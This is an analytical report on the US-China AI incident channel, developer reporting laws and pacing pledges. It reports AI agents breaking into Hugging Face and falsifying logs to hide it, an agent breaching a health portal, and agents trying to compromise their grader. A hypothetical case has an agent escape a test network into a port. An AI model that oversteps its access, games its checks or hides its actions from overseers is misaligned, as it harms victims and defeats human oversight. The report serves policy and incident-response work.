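Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published afterwards:

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
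| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text still says "AI". An official who read "super intelligence" in the narrower sense specialists use might conclude that the channel did not cover an ordinary AI agent that had hacked a hospital.

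The two texts describe the channel in nearly identical wording and with little detail. Both describe an agreement to establish it, but neither specifies when it will start working or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to warrant using it or what each side would tell the other.

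The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the ministry's one-page statement as light on details. It quotes Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. Neither government has explained how the military arrangement would fit with the AI channel, although some incidents, such as an AI agent entering a naval supply network, could fall under both.

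### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of the American aims. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models.

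Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

The next day Bessent told CNBC about a further understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the interview. The first is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might let a machine select every target once a general had approved the campaign.

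No written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Centrum.cz noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor compliance.

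China may have agreed to more than it published, but only one party has reported the promise, in two versions, so analysts have very little to compare with later behaviour. The promise also lacks the simplicity that Schelling thought a limit needed. Unlike "no nuclear launch without a human", which rules out a kind of action, "no major operation without a human" requires someone to decide what is major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the idea, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

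It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. On 21 November, UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* announced the dialogue for the 27th, but there seems to have been no public confirmation by 5 December that the two sides met. UDN also reported that the two sides had promised in September to hold a second round in the fourth quarter, and a December meeting would still meet that deadline. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

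### Could anyone have shown that it was an accident?

Meanwhile, AI agents had caused incidents of the kind the channel is meant to handle. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and tried to hide their actions by falsifying activity logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. VOA recounts both cases, citing Reuters for the first.

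Neither victim was an adversary of the United States. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

The false logs make this harder. Investigators usually treat an effort to hide as a sign of human intent, but they can't if an agent may hide its tracks during a test. They also can't rely on the victim's records to reconstruct what the agents did. The developer's own records might show what task it had set, but a suspicious government would ask whether someone had written them afterwards. If the developer had deposited cryptographic commitments with a third party before anything went wrong, of the kind proposed for checking training runs, they could show that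 the records already existed by then, but not that the developer had recorded everything.

The timing of the first message matters as much as the evidence. Imagine 200 intrusions by American agents into Chinese networks, 100 of them accidents and 100 espionage. Washington reports 80 of the accidents before China notices anything. It reports only 10 of the spying operations, because a report would end its access. Of the 90 early reports, 10 come from spies:

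10 / 90 = 11%

Now imagine instead that China discovers each intrusion first and demands an explanation. Washington calls 90 of the 100 accidents accidents. It says the same about 70 of the spying operations, since an exposed spy has little left to protect. China hears 160 such explanations, 70 of them false:

70 / 160 = 44%

China began at 50%, so it has learned almost nothing from an explanation given after discovery. These proportions are invented, but they show why a channel for reporting incidents promptly is far more useful than one for answering complaints.

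An early report can be more convincing if it includes details that a spy would lose too much by revealing, such as the machines the sender's agents had entered, the passwords and software flaws they had used, and the network addresses they had worked from. The sender could also announce the minute at which it would shut the agents down, so that China's engineers could watch the traffic stop. China would then know that this intrusion was over, though it might still suspect another one.

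The government responsible for sending the alert may not know about the incident. Anyone can build an agent with a commercial model, so an intrusion by an American model might be the work of a criminal in a third country. Under Bessent's phrase about each side's own models, Washington would still be responsible for the alert, and the developer's records might identify the customer. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and if someone ran such a model on a private computer, Beijing would have no records to consult.

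### What remains undefined

| Question | What the public statements establish | Answers that specialists have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | "AI incidents"; "serious" ones, in Bessent's account | Unauthorised access by an agent; serious physical or economic harm; a stolen model |
| Who sends and receives it? | Nothing | Dedicated technical staff in AI safety institutions or new regulators |
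| How soon? | Nothing beyond Bessent's hope for prompt warnings | No agreed figure |
| What follows? | Nothing | Consultation and review; rapid contact between leaders if nuclear systems are involved |

The incidents a channel covered would depend heavily on which of the suggested triggers was chosen. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because the company is based in the United States, and a breach like Australia's if the portal were American or Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that rule, the breach of a data portal might not qualify unless somebody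 could show that the loss of data had caused such harm.

A low threshold would also keep the line in use. American and Russian officers have exchanged missile notices through years of hostility partly because these messages are routine. A line reserved for catastrophes might go unused for years, and its staff wouldn't find out whether it worked until they needed it.

Any threshold for notice should depend on acts that both sides can observe. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to hack for commercial secrets with the intent of giving their companies an advantage. Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit, calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A rule that required notice only of "accidental" intrusions would have the same problem.

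The people staffing a hotline need authority as well as expertise. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that a hotline's effectiveness depended on how the text defined an incident and who staffed each end. An engineer who understands the alert can't promise that the armed forces will hold back, and a vice-premier who can make that promise may not be immediately available. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes quickly alerting the two leaders to incidents that affect nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance. She also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Whoever receives the first alert usually won't know which of these has happened, so the division is sensible only once officials know the cause.

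How quickly governments can notify each other also depends on how quickly companies report to them. Triolo thinks the United States and China would first have to require major developers to report serious incidents domestically. If a developer has three days to tell its own government, the other government might not find out for more than three days, even if Washington and Beijing have agreed to notify each other within four hours.

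### One alert, from laboratory to port

The most complete public proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing body through which the two countries would agree on definitions, routinely exchange information, follow set procedures to notify each other of incidents, and consult afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, covering military and civilian matters.

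A hypothetical case shows why the four functions depend on one another. An American developer is testing how well its agents find software flaws. At 2 a.m. one January day in San Francisco (6 p.m. in Beijing), an engineer sees that one agent has left the test network and used a stolen password to enter the computers of a Chinese container port.

1. **Definitions.** The two governments have already agreed on a category for unauthorised access by an agent to important infrastructure with no known damage. It calls for a notice within four hours and does not involve the leaders. Without the category, American lawyers might spend the night debating whether reading a port's files counts as an incident.
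2. **Routine information.** The two sides have exchanged reports on earlier escapes. The duty officer in Beijing therefore knows that such agents sometimes alter logs, and does not take the altered logs at the port as proof of a human saboteur.
3. **Notification.** By 4 a.m. the developer has told an American duty office, which contacts Beijing. The first message lists the addresses the agent used, the port computers it is known to have entered, and the time the developer cut it off. It also admits that nobody yet knows whether the agent left a copy of itself behind. The officer in Beijing reads the message back, and the port's engineers confirm that the traffic stopped at the stated time.
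4. **Review.** Two weeks later, technical staff compare the port's records with the developer's. China asks for all the agent's instructions. The developer refuses because these would reveal its testing methods, and offers those covering the hours of the intrusion.

The review may not satisfy China, but by then China will have had two weeks without further damage and several facts it could check for itself. Skipping the third step would be much worse. If the company's lawyers held the report until Monday, the port's engineers might find the agent first, and the American explanation would then look like an excuse.

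Other complications would test the design harder. If the port also served the Chinese navy, the officer in Beijing would have to tell the armed forces before they discovered the agent themselves. If the agent had got in through a software flaw that American intelligence was using elsewhere, American officials would be tempted to leave the flaw out of the message, even though it would be the detail most likely to convince China. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how it protects sensitive information. That applies to both sides here, because the port's operators won't want a list of its weaknesses circulating in Washington.

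Godek and Elmgren base their design on the 1998 maritime agreement between the American and Chinese armed forces. They argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. For military AI they would adapt three existing channels: the maritime talks, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the Defense Telephone Link. These channels have worked poorly in crises. China stopped both sets of talks when it suspended military contacts in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the telephone link but, as Kimmel recalls, the Chinese armed forces did not connect the call. The precedent suggests that the two countries can keep a dialogue going in ordinary times, which would be enough for definitions and routine exchange, but it gives much less reason to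 expect an answer during a crisis.

### Reservations in both capitals

Chinese officials and commentators doubt that Washington wants safety for its own sake. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and commentators said the Americans had asked for AI talks because they feared China was gaining an advantage, and would tighten controls whatever happened. American policy has given this suspicion some support. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026), China's commerce ministry called such rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. The ministry also complained that the US Treasury, whose secretary leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups without any factual basis.

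Asked whether the dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue it but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that China also supported multilateral rules on military AI and a role for the UN in a joint statement with the Netherlands. Trump, by contrast, had told the General Assembly two days before the September summit that his country totally rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

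In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article about what the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next, Gilad Abiri calls the agreement a good first step but objects that incident notification works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and says an idea that has become American policy stands in the way.

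The main reservation in Washington is that openness could give away the American lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that China wanted to stop American progress. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the lead makes him more willing to permit talks, since he believes he has little to lose. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes the September results may be close to the most the relationship will allow, but he still sees the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure.

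An incident channel needs less openness than Trump's remark suggests. The port alert revealed one agent's route and when it was shut down, but not how to build a better model. Sharing testing methods is riskier, because a government that explains how it looks for dangerous abilities may reveal which ones it has found.

Kimmel takes seriously the complaint that China gains from long, fruitless talks because they delay any change to the status quo. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, since talks let them announce a result after a difficult summit, look responsible and put off binding rules. Shared wording can also hide a lack of real agreement. For example, Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", which may mean protecting users or protecting China's own industry from foreigners.

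Kimmel also asked 13 specialists to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks. The seven former American officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other six, who were involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, were more hopeful about nearly every subject. The sample is tiny and comes from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, but the people who had negotiated with China were more pessimistic. The subjects that scored best on feasibility and importance combined included the use of AI to help make chemical and biological weapons, and threats from non-state groups, which the two governments can discuss without having to suspect each other.

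Trade relations will soon test the AI dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapses, the officials who are supposed to settle the details of the incident channel will also be conducting the trade dispute.

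## What do AI developers have to announce, and what do they announce by choice?

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing can pass on only what developers have told their governments. Developers also watch one another, out of fear of being overtaken rather than attacked. A developer that slows down for safety may lose its customers and best researchers to one that doesn't, so it would like to know whether the others are slowing down too, but it usually can't find out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the companies don't understand enough about one another's development practices, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

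### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Unlike rival states, American developers can sign contracts that the same courts will enforce, so a binding agreement to slow down would not require them to trust each other. But the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this ban could cover a "pacing" agreement, under which the leading laboratories would hold back new capabilities until safety research caught up. An existing law that shelters joint research offers only partial protection.

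Osgood's plan depends on inviting the rival to respond, but a company that invites a competitor to hold back may be breaking the law, even if it does so in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used an investor call to invite the company's only competitor to end a price war.

Under antitrust law, warning a competitor about a danger is much safer than discussing when either company will train its next model. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to have antitrust problems, so a developer can probably tell a competitor that an agent has escaped and which addresses it is using. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the 2014 statement a useful model for AI but notes that it doesn't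 settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or their release dates.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

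Lawyers quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* disagree about how much the purpose of an agreement matters. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, so the companies would have done better to talk about developing safety protocols together and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. If Bergmayer is right, "we will wait if you wait" is among the most legally risky promises a developer can make, even though it is the one a worried competitor would most like to hear.

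Common safety standards can go wrong too. European carmakers worked together on technology for cleaning exhaust fumes, then agreed not to clean them better than the law required, and were fined about a billion dollars.

### What the law requires

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
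| California, SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable public authority, such as the police | 24 hours | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk from a large developer's own use of its models | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | In force |
| California, SB 53 | The release of a new frontier model | The public | By the time of release | In force |
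| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A yearly audit of large developers | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A model that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or that its developer learns will reach it | The European Commission | Two weeks | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
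| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving such a model | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force |

None of these laws requires a developer to tell a competitor anything directly. Competitors can read the published safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, but those reports come out after the training run is over. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

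The European duty comes closest to advance notice, because a developer usually knows before a large run starts how much computing it will need. But the developer has two weeks to notify, and at the rate of useful work assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours. A developer that decided on a run one day and began it the next could therefore cross the threshold long before the notice was due. The Commission publishes a list of the models covered, from which competitors may learn that a model exists but not what its owner plans to do with it.

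California's definition of an incident is also narrow and may not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another clause covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. According to Holland & Knight, the agents also tried to compromise the system that was grading them, so that clause may apply, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't.

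Companies can also satisfy these laws without revealing much about how they make decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the Californian and European rules. It covers models used outside the company but only some of those used inside it. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California in addition to its own, older safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". He finds developers' published risk reports alarming and informative, but he doesn't know how to write a requirement that a company acting in bad faith couldn't get around.

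No federal law requires developers to report AI incidents. In July 2026, two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make California and New York's approach federal law, including incident reporting. It would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, worries that nobody could then act if the responsible federal official chose not to. Until Congress passes a similar law, the federal government, which has promised to alert Beijing, depends on developers to report incidents voluntarily or on California to pass on a report that may arrive two weeks late.

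### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is supposed to have four layers of control:

- Technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
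- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
- An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with a presidential order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine models before release.

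The signatories later agreed to some deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim to hold the board committee's first meeting to review compliance by the same date.

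Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor and announced a process, which makes these dates more useful than most voluntary promises. They won't necessarily see the auditor's findings, because the accord sends them to the company's own board. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits. The six companies did agree to meet regularly to work out shared standards. They can compare practices there with the government's approval, but they are not exempt from the Sherman Act.

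### Assessors inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further two weeks before the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and called this the key step in allowing others to verify any promise to slow down. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

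Amodei announced in advance that Anthropic would let in an evaluator, did so without waiting for anyone, and asked others to follow. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the clearest case of one developer matching another's step. The step was easy to copy because letting in an evaluator doesn't reduce output and so raises few questions under competition law.

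In October Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI may remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are giving less than the employee-like access they promised, partly because even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect.

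After four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, a METR report of 5 November concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up their own research. The report therefore gave competitors a reason to hurry, but not enough evidence to check how much Anthropic was accelerating and whether they needed to respond.

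Redactions also leave doubt about whether a company is keeping its word. Suppose competitors think 20 developers in 100 are breaking a pledge, and each developer publishes one report. Honest developers redact the key evidence half the time, to protect secrets, and dishonest ones redact it 90% of the time. Then 40 honest developers and 18 dishonest ones publish redacted reports, so the chance that a developer is breaking the pledge rises from 20% to 31% if its report is redacted.

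An evaluator could settle some questions without publishing secret data. It could confirm the day a training run started, or that nobody used a model for a particular purpose before a given date. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this narrow kind of monitoring always makes a deal possible. Competitors would still have to trust an evaluator that works on the company's premises and with the company's permission.

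### Pauses and delays in 2026

Restraint by individual developers became common in the second half of 2026. By August, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed it, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down now.

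Individual companies then took steps of their own. To reassure a competitor, such a step should come with advance notice, be something the competitor can check, and invite a response. Few of them meet all three conditions:

| Step | Announced beforehand? | Can competitors see it? | Known response by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (August) | No | No | Anthropic says it doesn't need to pause |
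| OpenAI pauses its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | Apparently not | No | No matching pause |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic (promised 12 September) | Yes | Yes, through their reports | OpenAI makes the same promise |
| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | Partly, in a share prospectus | No | OpenAI proposes common standards |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Yes | Only with evaluators' help | None |
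| Anthropic holds back general release of new frontier models | No clear advance notice | Yes | None |

OpenAI revealed the first pause on 18 August, after work had stopped, and announced new rules at the same time. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Competitors know about this rule in advance, but they can't tell when OpenAI applies it. OpenAI also kept many other jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

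Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), whose headline implies that pausing is losing, reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. A few weeks later, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and disclosed that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

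The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of AI news from SnipVote, reported it a week later. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the pause had ended on 1 October and that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The company can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

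Both pauses followed security failures, which makes them weak evidence of restraint. A developer that cared only about winning would also stop a training run to repair a leak. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to slow down: demand for its Astra model was straining its computing capacity, and it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports this, and also reports that Altman suggested to staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. OpenAI replies that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

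In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei set out what legislation should require and voluntarily took several steps towards it. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to protect its model weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay, which would make the delay a better signal if others could confirm this.

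Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody else saw the original date or will see pretraining start. The same blog found that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. This slightly helps Anthropic's case, because a company that misstates facts to investors can face lawsuits and penalties, so a prospectus binds it more than an essay does. However, the prospectus doesn't give the dates.

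The hold on general release is easier to observe, because customers notice when no new model appears. But it does little to reassure a competitor that fears being overtaken, since Anthropic can keep using the unreleased model. Competitors also lose their best chance to find out how good the model is. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, supported Amodei's call in September but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold what they had developed. If they all did so, each would know less about the others' progress.

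OpenAI published a proposal within hours of Amodei's second essay, perhaps in response. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards that would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and require each company to demonstrate safeguards before its models crossed a threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the measure they prefer, which is based on how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI published its own models' results, but outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist concedes that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI invited agreement without matching what Anthropic had done. Competition law on reciprocal restraint also gives each company a reason to describe whatever it does as its own idea.

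Governments responded less favorably. Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei had called for in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### How much time the delays buy

Amodei hopes that pacing could add a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. His main proposal for slowing automated research is a legally required waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which no developer could use a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is experimenting with the same idea through a 14-day period that exempts safety work.

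Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median delays to two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

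| Waiting period, if applied throughout | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Gould and Bostock) or 60 to 90 days (Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delay can be longer than the waiting period because each new generation of models has to wait in turn. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. All these figures depend on the same model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm one another, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

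Anthropic's six-week delay looks much less effective. The AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The company's research continues while pretraining is delayed, so most of what drives progress is unaffected. A competitor deciding whether it can slow down would see a three-day delay by the leader as almost no concession.

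The delay can also be judged by how the time is used. Amodei presents it as time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people want). If the work makes the weights much harder to steal, the benefit could outweigh the lost days. Amodei says Anthropic has also made larger sacrifices. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and he thinks it probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly because it lets a company practise.

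Lifland disagrees with Amodei more deeply about what an announcement should accomplish. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China kept racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. This is close to Osgood's approach and has the same weakness. Someone must decide how long to wait for an answer when the American lead may be only months.

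### Accusations of self-interest

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has called the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. According to Axios, he dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit established companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related complaint from the opposite political direction. He agrees that the AI race needs restraining but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

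If every developer waited 60 days, the leader would keep its place, but the waiting period applies to models at the frontier, so it would slow Anthropic and OpenAI directly and wouldn't affect a small newcomer until it caught up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for the harm they carelessly cause, which one wouldn't expect from a firm seeking protection. He agrees with Karpf that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. None of this shows that his proposals are free of self-interest. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of his essay, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

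Anthropic's own record is a stronger reason for doubt. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to hold back increasingly capable models until it had safeguards to match, and to define the safeguards for each level of risk before building models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that by May 2025 the company had released a model at the third level without the full definition of the fourth that it had originally promised. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment.

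In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. The argument is reasonable, but it is also a textbook commitment problem, because Anthropic withdrew the promise when competition made it hard to keep, which is when it was meant to apply. Anthropic changed the policy openly, so nobody paying attention relied on a promise that no longer existed. But a competitor reading about a 14-day wait in November had good reason to ask how long Anthropic would keep to it, particularly as Anthropic calls it an experiment.

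### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

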